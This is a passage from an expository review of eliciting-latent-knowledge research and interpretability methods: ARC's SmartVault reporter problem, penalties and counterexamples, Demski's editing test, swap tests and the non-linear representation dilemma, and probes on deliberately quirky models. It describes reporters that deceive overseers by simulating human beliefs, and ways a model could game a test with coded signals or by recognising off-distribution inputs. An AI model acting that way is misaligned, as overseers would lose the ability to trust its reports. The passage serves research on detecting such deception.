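This reporter is partly honest, because it also looks for evidence about the diamond itself. Christiano and colleagues hope to improve such penalties until even a typical bad reporter contains a direct translator, which they could then separate from the reporter's shortcuts. They think this is plausible but less than 50% likely.

### Penalising reporters that work with many predictors

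A direct translator is tailored to one particular predictor. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal. In another predictor, these variables could stand for something else, and the answer would be nonsense. A human simulator only needs to find the footage, so it works with any predictor that stores footage in the same way. The penalty could therefore be the logarithm of the number of predictors with which a reporter gives plausible answers.

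Nobody can count these predictors, so Christiano and colleagues estimate how hard it is to find one. Their algorithm starts from the real predictor and trains an alternative that has small weights and still gets plausible answers from the reporter. If a much simpler predictor also gets plausible answers, the reporter depends little on the details of the real one and receives a high penalty.

A human simulator can avoid the penalty by checking which predictor it is reading. It stores a description of the expected predictor, makes one random spot check before each answer, and responds with nonsense if something doesn't match. It then works with only one predictor, and the check takes little extra computation. The stored description could be short even for an enormous predictor, such as one that simulates physics by applying the same few laws to every atom. But that predictor would also need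 a detailed starting state for the world, including the people in it, which is much harder to describe. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this difficulty is enough to make the proposal work, but they do not consider the question settled.

Two entries in the contest tried to repair this by penalising any reporter that someone could easily convert into one that works with many predictors. Deleting the check would normally be easy, but a reporter's internal workings could be so scrambled that converting it would be as hard as training a human simulator from scratch. The Alignment Research Center points out that many researchers believe indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong form of such scrambling, is possible.

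### Penalising activations that reveal the footage

A human simulator needs activations that contain enough information about the footage, while a direct translator may not. Some contest entries therefore add a second network, a reconstructor, to predict the footage from the same activations the reporter receives. The reporter receives a penalty if the reconstructor succeeds. This in effect removes the information a reader would need to infer the answer for itself, whereas amnesic probing removes the conclusion.

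If the reporter can use different activations for each input, the earlier problem with the hacked camera returns. An activation that records the hack may show that a person will notice nothing wrong, but reveal little about the footage or whether the diamond is still there. On such inputs, predicting what a person will believe can incur a lower penalty than determining the truth.

If the reporter always has to read the same few activations for a given question, an honest reporter may be unable to answer, because the predictor might store facts as a list of statements in an internal language, placed according to the order in which it derived them. Another option is to give each of many reporters a random selection of activations, in the hope that some selections are enough for translation but not for simulation. But if simulation needs far fewer activations than translation, almost every selection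 that permits translation will also permit simulation.

Other entrants proposed compressing the predictor's state into a short code that contains the answers to many questions but not the footage. The compressor itself could then simulate a person's judgment of which answers are likely and design the shortest code for those answers. That code would contain only the answers, so it would be shorter than any code that kept more of the predictor's state for an honest reporter to translate. The Center is not sure that a compressor could do this with a realistic amount of computation, and treats the possibility as an extra pessimistic assumption.

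### Using the reporter to edit the predictor

Abram Demski won one of the contest's 32 prizes, which went to proposals that overcame every counterexample the Center had listed so far. Demski's proposal resembles a swap test, in that it edits the predictor's state and reruns part of the computation. But a swap test uses an alignment map to choose what to edit, whereas here the choice depends on the reporter's own answers. The Center describes the procedure as follows:

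1. Run the predictor on an input and let a person question the reporter.
2. Choose a question and a different answer to it, such as that the diamond was gone after ten minutes.
3. Find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give this answer.
4. Recompute everything in the predictor that lies downstream of the change.
5. Ask the reporter other questions about the new state, and let a person judge whether the answers are plausible.

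The person knows what the edited state is supposed to represent, even if the original plan was too complex to understand. In Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* (2022), nobody tells the reporter about the supposition. It has to answer each question by examining the predictor, without knowing which answer the person asked to change.

Suppose the predictor's state contains the diamond's location and the camera footage at minutes 10 and 11. The location at minute 11 depends on the location at minute 10, and the footage at each minute depends on the location at that minute. In the original run, the diamond stays on its pedestal. We ask for a change that makes the reporter say that the diamond is gone at minute 10.

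| Reporter | Smallest change | Answer for minute 11 after the rerun | Answer when a real thief fools the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Diamond's location at minute 10 | Gone | Gone |
| Human simulator | Footage at minute 10 | Present | Present |
| Human simulator with a signal | The signal | Gone | Present |

With the direct translator, changing the diamond's earlier location also changes its later one. With the ordinary human simulator, the edit has to change the footage at minute 10. Nothing else depends on that footage, so the diamond appears to be back a minute later. A person would find this sequence strange, so this reporter fails the test.

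The third reporter uses part of the predictor's state as a signal. As long as the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person watching the footage. If someone has tampered with the signal, the reporter interprets the change as a coded message, such as "suppose the diamond is gone at minute 10", and simulates a person answering questions under that supposition. In a large predictor, changing the signal may require a much smaller edit than moving the diamond, in which case the search in step 3 will select the smaller edit. The answers will seem plausible because they are the ones a person would give. But a real theft doesn't change the signal, so the reporter says the diamond is safe.

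Demski had already described a similar counterexample. In the original proposal, the reporter makes the edits itself, so it could write the requested supposition in one part of the predictor and read it back later. Demski notes that reading the same place for every question would look suspicious, and asks whether this could be used to repair the proposal. Checking for this pattern might catch the simplest version. But a reporter could also spread its message over many variables, and an honest reporter would have good reason to keep reading the same place if the predictor had a central index of its conclusions.

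An experimenter could also reject any edit that produces unnatural activations, which would rule out a signal that never changes on real inputs. But a message could consist of small changes that are each within the normal range and form a recognisable pattern only together.

The Center's other counterexample concerns non-local reporters, whose answers do not each depend on a fixed set of variables. If the predictor stores its conclusions as a list of statements, the diamond's location might affect many of them. The smallest change that flips one answer could then leave the statements contradicting each other. In that case even a direct translator, which reports honestly, would give implausible answers, and the test would penalise it.

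Demski also acknowledges that the person's judgement is not a gold standard. The predictor may understand what a theft would cause better than the person does, so an honest answer can seem implausible to the person. Demski still considers the person's judgement useful evidence when the correct answers are not known.

### Training against a test and auditing with it

The reporter with a signal is an odd design, and training on labelled questions alone does not favor it. It has an advantage only when the test is part of training. If we instead train a reporter without the test, apply the test once afterwards and discard the reporter if it fails, the test does not influence what training produces.

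Suppose that out of 1,000 such training runs, 900 produce ordinary human simulators, 90 produce direct translators and 10 produce human simulators that happen to pass the audit. Then 90 of the 100 reporters that pass are honest. If we train against the test, we can no longer rely on these proportions, because training may make human simulators that pass much more common.

An audit also loses much of its value if the developer repeats the training until a reporter passes. Suppose the method never produces an honest reporter, and the 1,000 runs produce 990 ordinary human simulators and 10 that pass by accident. Each run then has a 1% chance of producing a reporter that wrongly passes, but a developer who keeps retraining will always end up with one. Adjusting the training method after each failure creates a further problem, because it selects for methods that produce passes, whether or not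 the reporters are honest.

The probing experiments in earlier sections were audits. Training a small probe only on labels does not reward it for developing a code for suppositions, so the signal counterexample does little to undermine those results. But an audit can only reject a reporter, and the Center wants a way to train a better one.

An audit also becomes less reliable if the reporter can reason about its own training. Christiano and colleagues expect that a sufficiently powerful model could tell when an input could not have come from the training set, and could then behave differently. Edited activations might be especially easy to recognise.

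Their own practical approach accepts imperfect tests. If they had to deal with a powerful AI system at short notice, they would train many reporters with different penalties and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter reported tampering. They reason that a reporter that fails will most likely repeat what a person would say, so an answer no person would have given deserves attention even if only one reporter gives it. This reasoning would no longer apply if training rewarded reporters for alarming answers.

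### Whether human simulation is cheap

If direct translation is simpler and faster than human simulation, most of the counterexamples fail. Christiano and colleagues show that human simulation can be simpler and faster, using an example based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. The predictor represents individual cells, but people see only the number of live cells in blocks of 1,000 by 1,000 and think in terms of larger objects. A direct translator needs to store the pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator needs the rules for how the objects behave, and these rules grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, human simulation is simpler, and by a similar argument faster.

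This example shows that the assumption can be true, but not that it is true of any particular network. Human simulation may also be slow, because it requires working backwards from the footage to its causes, which can be extremely difficult, while the direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalties on computing time more promising than the other proposals they had considered up to that point. The training questions would have to be hard for a human simulator and easy for a direct translator. A question about an encrypted message would not work, because neither reporter could read the message.

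Checking for consistency across many inputs could make human simulation require more computation. Suppose a plan has some property that, unknown to people, gives it a 49% chance of tampering with the camera. The plan also has a 1% chance of really protecting the diamond, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People would consider tampering and real protection equally unlikely in advance, so a human simulator reports each in about 25% of all cases and almost never reports both together. The two events are independent in the predictor, and independent events with those rates would coincide about 6% of the time. The lack of overlap in the reports suggests that the answers come from human inference.

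A human simulator could adjust its answers to hide this pattern, but this would first require finding where people's beliefs differ from the predictor's. Running the predictor on many inputs to find these differences would take a lot of computation. The breaker responds that a model only twice the size of the human model might reveal the same mistakes, even if the predictor is a trillion times larger than the human model. Christiano and colleagues consider this response far from conclusive.

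For an ordinary probe, the relative difficulty of simulation depends on the question, as it did for the linear probe in the three-bit example. The worst-case argument is therefore not a general reason to think that a probe is simulating, but it does mean that we need to check how difficult simulation is for each kind of reader and each question.

### Changing the input instead

An experimenter could avoid tampered signals by changing only the predictor's input and letting it run normally. This limits what the test can detect, because direct edits can create many states that no input produces. The two readers in the three-bit example disagree only on such states, so changing inputs could never distinguish them.

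The SmartVault differs from this example because the two reporters disagree on some real inputs, those where a plan fools the camera. But people don't know which answer is correct. Christiano and colleagues consider asking a trusted person to operate the vault, try to deceive other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose there are a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90, so a reporter that simulates the observer would give the wrong answer.

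But a reporter would pass if it simulated a more careful person who checks all hundred vulnerabilities. It would still give wrong answers if the AI system exploited a fact about transistors that no person knows. Searching for pairs of inputs with the same footage but different answers would not solve the problem either, because a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed could produce such pairs. Changing inputs prevents the reporter from receiving coded messages through edits, but people still have to know the correct answers.

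### Later formal work

Friedl and colleagues proved two theorems about systems that learn from an evaluator's judgements. In their model, the evaluator rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess. They call a system robustly capable if it earns the highest expected reward under every input distribution being considered. They first proved that if the evaluator makes mistakes the system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system will copy the evaluator and be dishonest. The second theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. In that case, a training method that doesn't favor any robustly capable system over the others may produce one that simulates the evaluator.

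The first theorem implies that a penalty must do more than break a tie if the labels contain predictable mistakes. Training will then prefer the honest reporter only if

$$\lambda\,[R(\text{simulator}) - R(\text{translator})] > L(\text{translator}) - L(\text{simulator})$$

so the difference in penalties must outweigh the benefit of copying mistakes. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, training could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000.

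The second theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions. An honest system and an evaluation simulator both give perfect answers during training, so a method that doesn't favor one over the other may produce either. The theorem does not establish how likely each outcome is. It also does not rule out dependence tests, because a method that uses such a test selects systems by more than their answers.

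This work also does not settle the dispute over how much computation translation requires. The model does not account for computation, and it assumes that people and the AI system describe the world with the same variables. In the Center's counterexamples, translation requires a lot of computation mainly because people and the AI system use different variables.

Christiano and colleagues were most excited about a different approach, which looks at *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. A direct translator is consistent because the predictor's own variables are related in the right way, while a human simulator is consistent because it searches for a story that fits the footage. A reporter that passes by anticipating the test would be consistent for another reason, so the approach might detect it. However, they had no definition of a "reason" precise enough to carry this out.

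The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies a similar idea directly to the predictor. It proposes finding the normal reason why the predicted footage shows the diamond in its vault in training examples without tampering, then checking whether the same reason applies to a new input. This does not require a reporter to translate the predictor's conclusions, so there may be no human simulator to rule out. But someone would still need to find the reason inside a large network and recognise when it no longer applies. The Center describes the strategy as only a vague hope.

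## How much computing the test's own mapping may do

The swap tests described so far used simple alignment maps, which either picked out units or rotated the activations and picked out coordinates. Causal abstraction allows any reversible map, since the experimenter only has to translate the activations into new variables, swap one of them and translate back. A powerful map could compute the conclusion while translating the activations and undo that computation while translating back. The experimenter would then credit the network with a computation the map performed, and the test itself would contain reader-side inference.

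### A map that supplies the exclusive-or

Suppose a layer stores two bits, $a$ and $b$, and the rest of the network outputs $a$. Someone proposes that the network works in a roundabout way: it computes the exclusive-or $z = a \oplus b$ and then outputs $z \oplus b$. This algorithm gives the right output on every input, because the second exclusive-or cancels the first. To test it, we use a map that rewrites the layer as $z$ and $b$:

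$$(a, b) \mapsto (a \oplus b,\; b), \qquad (z, b) \mapsto (z \oplus b,\; b)$$

Let the base be $a=1$, $b=0$ and the source $a=1$, $b=1$. The map turns the base into $z=1$, $b=0$. The source has $z=0$, so the swap gives $z=0$, $b=0$, which translates back to $a=0$, $b=0$. The network and the proposed algorithm both output 0. They agree on all 16 pairs of inputs, so the network passes the test perfectly even though it never computes an exclusive-or. A swap that never had any effect would score 50%.

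Checking for unnatural activations would not help, because real inputs produce every edited state in this example. Running a reader on the edited state would not help either, because a reader that computes the exclusive-or of $a$ and $b$ always gives the source's value, just as a reader that returned a stored $z$ would. Swapping $z$ alone distinguished these readers in the earlier three-bit example, but here the "swap of $z$" actually edits $a$.

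If the network outputs 1 whenever its first number exceeds ½, no linear map can pass this test, because linear maps cannot compute exclusive-or.

### Why any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this works in general. For any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, some reversible map gives an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. The proof makes five assumptions:

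- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, as they almost surely do in transformers.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own place, in the right order, with at least one coordinate left over in each layer.
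- The network solves the task.

The construction works because there are far more possible activations than inputs. The inputs are countable, so only countably many activations ever occur, including those that result from swaps in earlier layers. One can therefore choose a map for which every coordinate of the translated vector has a different value for each of these activations, so that each coordinate identifies the whole input.

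The test then copies one coordinate from the source and keeps the rest from the base. The copied coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base, so the combination determines what the algorithm would output. Uncountably many activations lead the network to that output and only countably many are in use, so the map can translate the combination back into an unused activation that gives the output. In effect, the map contains a table of the right answer for every pair of inputs.

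The unused activation can be arbitrarily close to a real one that gives the same output, so measuring divergence does not protect against the construction. Large divergence is also not specific to overpowered maps. Grant and colleagues found that even edits along a single mean direction push activations outside their natural range.

The fifth assumption matters less than it appears to, because it guarantees the right output only when nothing is swapped. In that case, translating an activation and then translating it back leaves it unchanged. When a swap combines two different inputs, the map can determine the answer whether or not the network could have computed it, so a network that cannot do a task can still pass a swap test for it.

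### Networks that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as maps in their experiments. Each layer splits the vector in two and adds a function of one half to the other half. Subtraction can undo this step. The exclusive-or map above has the same form.

One task was to decide whether $(w = x) = (y = z)$, the equality task from the earlier work on distributed alignment search. The target network had three layers of 16 units and was over 99% accurate. With linear maps, the score for an algorithm that first computes both equalities dropped substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the network stores them in earlier layers. With a ten-layer nonlinear map, the score was close to perfect in every layer. In the best of five runs, a similar map also reached over 80% in the first layer of a network with random weights, where guessing would give about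 50%.

The result was more extreme in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task, described earlier, was to choose which of two names completes a sentence, and the variable was the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights at every size. They also fitted the algorithm, less accurately, to the trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task.

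These experiments do not show which algorithm the trained networks use, so Sutter and colleagues trained networks to follow a known one. The task was to compute $(p \wedge q) \vee (q \wedge r)$, where each of $p$, $q$ and $r$ is true when two given vectors are equal. One algorithm stores $p \wedge q$ and $q \wedge r$, and the other stores $q$ and $p \vee r$. The two algorithms give the same output for every input. The table shows approximate interchange intervention accuracy in the layer where training had placed these variables.

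| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Map | Score for $p \wedge q$, $q \wedge r$ | Score for $q$, $p \vee r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p \wedge q$, $q \wedge r$ | Linear | 100% | 75% |
| $p \wedge q$, $q \wedge r$ | Nonlinear | near 100% | near 100% |
| $q$, $p \vee r$ | Linear | 65% | 100% |
| $q$, $p \vee r$ | Nonlinear | 100% | 100% |

The test identified the right algorithm each time with linear maps but could not distinguish the two algorithms with nonlinear maps. This demonstrates the problem clearly but only weakly supports using linear maps, because the training had put each variable into its own group of units, which ordinary training might not do.

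In practice, even a powerful map can fail a test. On the equality task, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies the first vector and compares it later. Their nonlinear map stayed at around 50%. It scored below 55% even on the 1.28 million swaps it was trained on, but when they trained it on only 1,000 swaps, it scored above 99% on those. A map of finite size can store only a limited amount of the table that the theorem requires.

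### Linear maps and the carried one

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Experimenters who allow only linear maps may miss conclusions that a network stores in some other form, but if they allow any map, passing the test is uninformative. There is no principled way to choose a limit in between.

The obvious way to limit the mapping is to assume that networks store their conclusions linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give some reasons to favour this assumption: later parts of a network can easily read linear information, and nobody has yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because most researchers have searched with linear maps, and after the theorem a discovery made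 with a nonlinear map would be hard to believe. Some small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence are counterexamples to the assumption, since they store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length.

Work on addition shows how hard it is to decide how much computing to allow the map. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, but rotations fail to find a variable for whether to carry a one. Putting such a variable's value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) therefore also allowed any invertible linear map on just two of the coordinates after the rotation. Swaps then worked well, but further checks suggested that the network does not use what the map found.

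A linear map can go wrong like this because it can read along one direction and write along another. Swapping a single coordinate has the form

$$\hat{h} = h_{\text{base}} + u\,w^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}), \qquad w^{\top}u = 1$$

where $w$ is the direction the map reads and $u$ the direction it writes. Suppose a language model has a direction $g$ that separates "man" from "woman" and a perpendicular direction $n$ that makes the next verb singular or plural. Setting $u = \kappa n$ and $w = g + n/\kappa$ satisfies the condition for any $\kappa > 0$. A swap then moves the state along $n$ by $\kappa$ times the difference in gender, and a large enough $\kappa$ makes the subject's gender control the number of the verb. No competent model of English works that way. Yet the team found such a map for the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, and proved that one exists whenever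 the two groups of inputs are well enough separated and tightly enough clustered.

They call the result a parasite feature. A rotation is safer because it must read and write along the same direction ($u = w$). In the gender example, it can pass at most half of the difference to the verb. That may still be enough, and the paper proves a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

The checks on the carry are useful because they do not depend on the swap score. The team moved prompts to points across the two-dimensional plane it had found with the map, and recorded how the output changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed by ten when prompts were moved along the other. The real prompts were all in a region where the answer did not change. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural prompts were in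 the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

Deleting the plane from the network's activations reduced its accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at 99.1%. This is good evidence that the network barely relies on the plane, although language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. The network may still represent the carry in a nonlinear form that these maps could not detect.

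### New names and new inputs

In another reply, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem that, with unrestricted maps, every network that meets its assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. They are willing to call this implementation because the map gives an experimenter full control over the network's output. But they think a good explanation should also predict what the network does on inputs nobody has tried, and a map that doesn't reflect how the network works is unlikely to do so.

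In Sutter and colleagues' original tests, the sentences were new but could include names used in training. They then trained the map on one set of names and tested it on a different set. On the 410-million-parameter model with random weights, even complex maps no longer worked. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still scored 100%, and the linear map did reasonably well.

This removes maps that work like a table of answers, but not maps that compute the answers. The exclusive-or map is a short rule that works on every input, so no held-out data would expose it. Similarly, a trained language model probably represents names in a more orderly way than a random model does. A map could use that order to compare the names in a sentence, and it would then succeed with new names even if the model never compared them. Control tasks for probes have the same weakness.

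### Charging for complexity

Results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model suggest that the complexity a map needs to pass the test is also somewhat informative. The model starts to learn the name task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer map was near perfect at every stage, including before training began. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and linear maps came close only at the end, roughly following the model's own accuracy.

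The results suggest that training made the variable easier to read, and perhaps that the model stores it linearly. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have been learning part of the task. Researchers also haven't agreed on how heavily to penalize a map's complexity. They never settled the same question for probes, where a more powerful probe also makes it harder to distinguish what a network has computed from what it has merely retained. A small penalty would not rule out the exclusive-or map, which needs only one step.

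### Comparing with a network that lacks the knowledge

A baseline avoids having to set a price. The experimenter trains the same kind of map on a network with random weights and checks whether the score falls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this a significance test for explanations of any kind. If $T$ is the score on the real network and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are the scores on $B$ randomised ones, the p-value is

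$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : T_i \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

This test needs at least 19 random networks to reach a p-value of 0.05. The nonlinear maps for Pythia would clearly fail it on familiar names, because random networks also scored 100% there, but the maps might pass on new names.

Passing a comparison with a random network would show that training made a difference, but not which difference. A random network lacks both the conclusion and the orderly representation of names from which a map could compute it. A more useful control is a network that represents the inputs just as well but has not computed the conclusion. The small trained Pythia models come closest, since they have learned from text but cannot do the task. With familiar names, maps could be fitted to these models too. The new names were tried only on the larger model, so the most important comparison, the small models with new names,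 is missing.

A pass is little evidence that the target network computed the conclusion itself until the same kind of map has failed on a random network. That failure counts only if the map was trained well enough. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a map to a random Pythia model with 31 million parameters, the error barely moved between steps 4,000 and 6,000, then suddenly fell. Had they stopped at step 5,000, the random network would have appeared to fail the test. They never found a good map for one version of the 410-million-parameter model that had learned the task, and they suspect that they had not trained the map well enough.

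## Whether the network's use of a feature vouches for the probe's answer

Suppose an experimenter edits a network's activations along the direction that a probe reads, and the network's output changes. Some researchers see this as a reason to trust the probe, because it reads something the network relies on. Others point out that we most want to know what a network has computed when its output does not reveal it. In such cases, a probe may correctly report what the network has computed by reading a direction that has no effect on the output, and it would then fail a test based on behaviour.

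### The case for requiring use

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. The network counts as using the information if its performance gets worse when an edit reduces that information and changes nothing else.

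The difficulty is that nobody knows how the later layers decode the activations. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for them. If $h$ is the activation vector and $a$ is the edit, every plausible probe $g$ must become less certain of its answer:

$$H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the probe's prediction. A plausible probe is accurate, and Harding suggests it should also be linear and no larger than its accuracy requires.

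In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for a belief-like representation of truth: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the network. Accuracy is not enough because other features can match the truth on the available data. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) measured one such feature, the probability that a language model assigns to a text. For simple statements about which country a city is in, probability and truth had a correlation of 0.85 in LLaMA-2-70B. When the statements contained "not", the correlation was −0.63. A probe trained only on statements without "not" could therefore read probability and still appear to detect truth.

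Requiring that the network use a feature rules out correlated features that the network ignores, but not text probability, because a language model's output depends on the probability it assigns to a text.

### Reflecting the activations of quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, studied the problem in models with known faults. They finetuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

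Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They scored each probe on a scale where 0% matches a probe trained on Bob's answers and 100% matches a probe trained and tested on the correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method scored 89%, or 75% when they trained it only on easy questions and tested it on hard ones. These probes could therefore often recover the right answer when the model gave the wrong one.

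In a separate experiment, Mallen and colleagues tested whether the directions the probes read affect the output. They reflected each activation vector across the plane that passes through the average activation and is perpendicular to the probe's direction:

$$h' = h - 2\langle h - \mu_h,\, w\rangle\, w$$

Here $\mu_h$ is the average activation and $w$ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length one. The angle brackets give the distance from $h$ to the plane, and subtracting twice that distance moves $h$ to its mirror image. For example, if the average is (1, 1) and the probe reads the first coordinate, the point (4, 3) moves to (−2, 3). The probe's score goes from 3 above average to 3 below. This reversal follows from the formula, so only the network's response to the edit can be informative.

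Mallen and colleagues ran each experiment on 300 examples and compared the model's output with Bob's answers. Difference-in-means directions, which run from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones, had a much larger effect than directions from logistic regression or linear discriminant analysis, two standard ways to train a linear classifier. Marks and Tegmark had also found that difference-in-means directions influence outputs more.

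Their explanation resembles Kumar and colleagues' objection to INLP. If another feature overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts its direction to reduce the interference, so moving a representation along that direction also changes things unrelated to truth.

A proof by Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, an AI research group, gives another reason. Let $\delta$ be the difference-in-means direction. The weights $\beta$ of any linear predictor that does better than a constant guess must have a positive inner product with $\delta$, so a push along $\delta$ raises the score of every such predictor. The proof also shows that among all directions of length one, that of $\delta$ has the best worst-case effect.

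For example, suppose $\delta = (1, 0)$ and the later layers respond to $\beta = (1, 2)$. A push of length one along $\delta$ raises their response by 1. A classifier could have learned the direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, which also has a positive inner product with $\delta$. But a push of length one along the classifier's direction lowers the response by about 0.7.

The proof allows the network's concept to differ from the one in the labels. If a network relied on what most people believe, and this correlated with truth, pushing the network's activations along the truth direction could still change its output. A large effect on behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the network and the probe use the same concept.

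Results from the quirky models also give little reason to judge a probe by its influence on the output. When Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's, the difference-in-means probes scored 76% and the logistic regression probes 81%, although the difference-in-means probes had much more influence. When they trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones, the two scored about the same, at 69% and 68%.

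Probes recovered the truth from Bob's prompts best in the middle layers, where reflection had a relatively small effect. In later layers, probes sometimes repeated Bob's answer instead. Choosing the layer where edits have the most effect could therefore mean choosing a worse probe. Mallen and colleagues caution that the small effect in the middle layers may come from errors that build up after an unnatural edit. In early layers, reflection reduced the output to chance whichever probe was used.

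### Taking a truth probe apart

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) recorded both a probe's score and the model's answer after the same edits. They told Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true. A linear probe at layer 20 still separated true from false statements almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98.

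They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. This one had 16,384 directions, which they call features. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and strength $f_i$, they removed a group of features $S$ by computing

$$\tilde h = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i d_i$$

To choose the groups, they ranked the features by alignment with the probe, $|w^\top d_i|$, and separately by the gradient, which measures how much the model's preference for "True" over "False" responds to a tiny change in a feature. The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200.

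Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed the answer for 6%, and removing random features changed it for 1%. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's score more, by a relative 0.24 compared with 0.05 for the shared features. In every case, the model still answered "True" or "False".

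The gap between the shared and probe-only groups was smaller on new data. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the rates were 12.2% and 8.5%. A further comparison also complicates the contrast between what the probe reads and what the model uses. These are averages over five runs, with 16 features in each group:

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
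|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Ranked high on both lists | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The method in the first row also considers how strongly each feature is active, and the features it selects had the largest effect on both the probe and the model. Much of the apparent separation therefore comes from ranking features by alignment, which ranks some rarely active features highly. Tiwari and colleagues draw the same limited conclusion, that a probe's weights alone do not identify the features the model uses.

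Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the model's answers, so the model uses something along that direction. Most answers stayed the same even though the probe was nearly perfect, so anyone who requires a large effect on behaviour might reject this probe for the wrong reason.

The model also did not consistently give false answers. In a sample of 800 statements, it answered "True" 710 times before the edit. Removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, which Tiwari and colleagues take as a sign of directional control. The difference is smaller as a share of each starting answer, with 12% of the "True" answers changing compared with 4% of the "False" answers.

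### Where a network stores a count and where it uses it

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes and swaps across the layers of a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and keeps a vector for each. An additional vector, CLS, collects information for the final answer. They finetuned the network to count between one and ten objects, and it reached 100% accuracy.

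The swaps used pairs of images that differed in the number of objects. In one test, one image contained only object A, and the other contained objects A and B. The swap copied the vector for object A from the two-object image into the one-object image. Object A was already there, so a vector that represented only that object should have made no difference. But in the middle layers, the swap changed the network's answer from one to two.

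| Vector | Result | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object patch | Probe's accuracy on the count | Low | Rising, but weak | Above 90% |
| Object patch | Swap can change the answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| CLS | Probe's accuracy on the count | Low | Above 90% | High |
| CLS | Swap can change the answer | No | No | Yes |

The count is therefore easiest to decode from object patches in layers where swapping them no longer has an effect. In CLS, decoding becomes easy several layers before swaps start to have an effect. Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers the network is still moving information from the object patches to CLS, which would replace whatever a swap had put there.

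The results for the last layers are not very surprising, because the final classifier in this kind of network usually reads only CLS, so object patches cannot affect the answer after the last exchange of information between positions. The probes may have done poorly in the middle layers because they had only about 750 training examples (1,000 images with a quarter held out) for vectors of 768 numbers. They also had to identify an exact count from one to ten, while the main swaps only tested a preference for two over one. With more objects, swaps often moved the answer towards the source's count without reaching it, so the vectors may carry only a rough count.

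Decodability and use can also diverge during training. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tracked 12 properties through the training of two Pythia language models. They measured how strongly the gradient of the model's prediction error was concentrated in the directions that a probe reads, and subtracted the same measure for a control probe trained on random labels. For part of speech, the resulting measure peaked and then fell, while probe performance generally kept rising. However, gradients measure use only approximately. In the Gemma experiment, removing the features with the highest gradients changed few answers.

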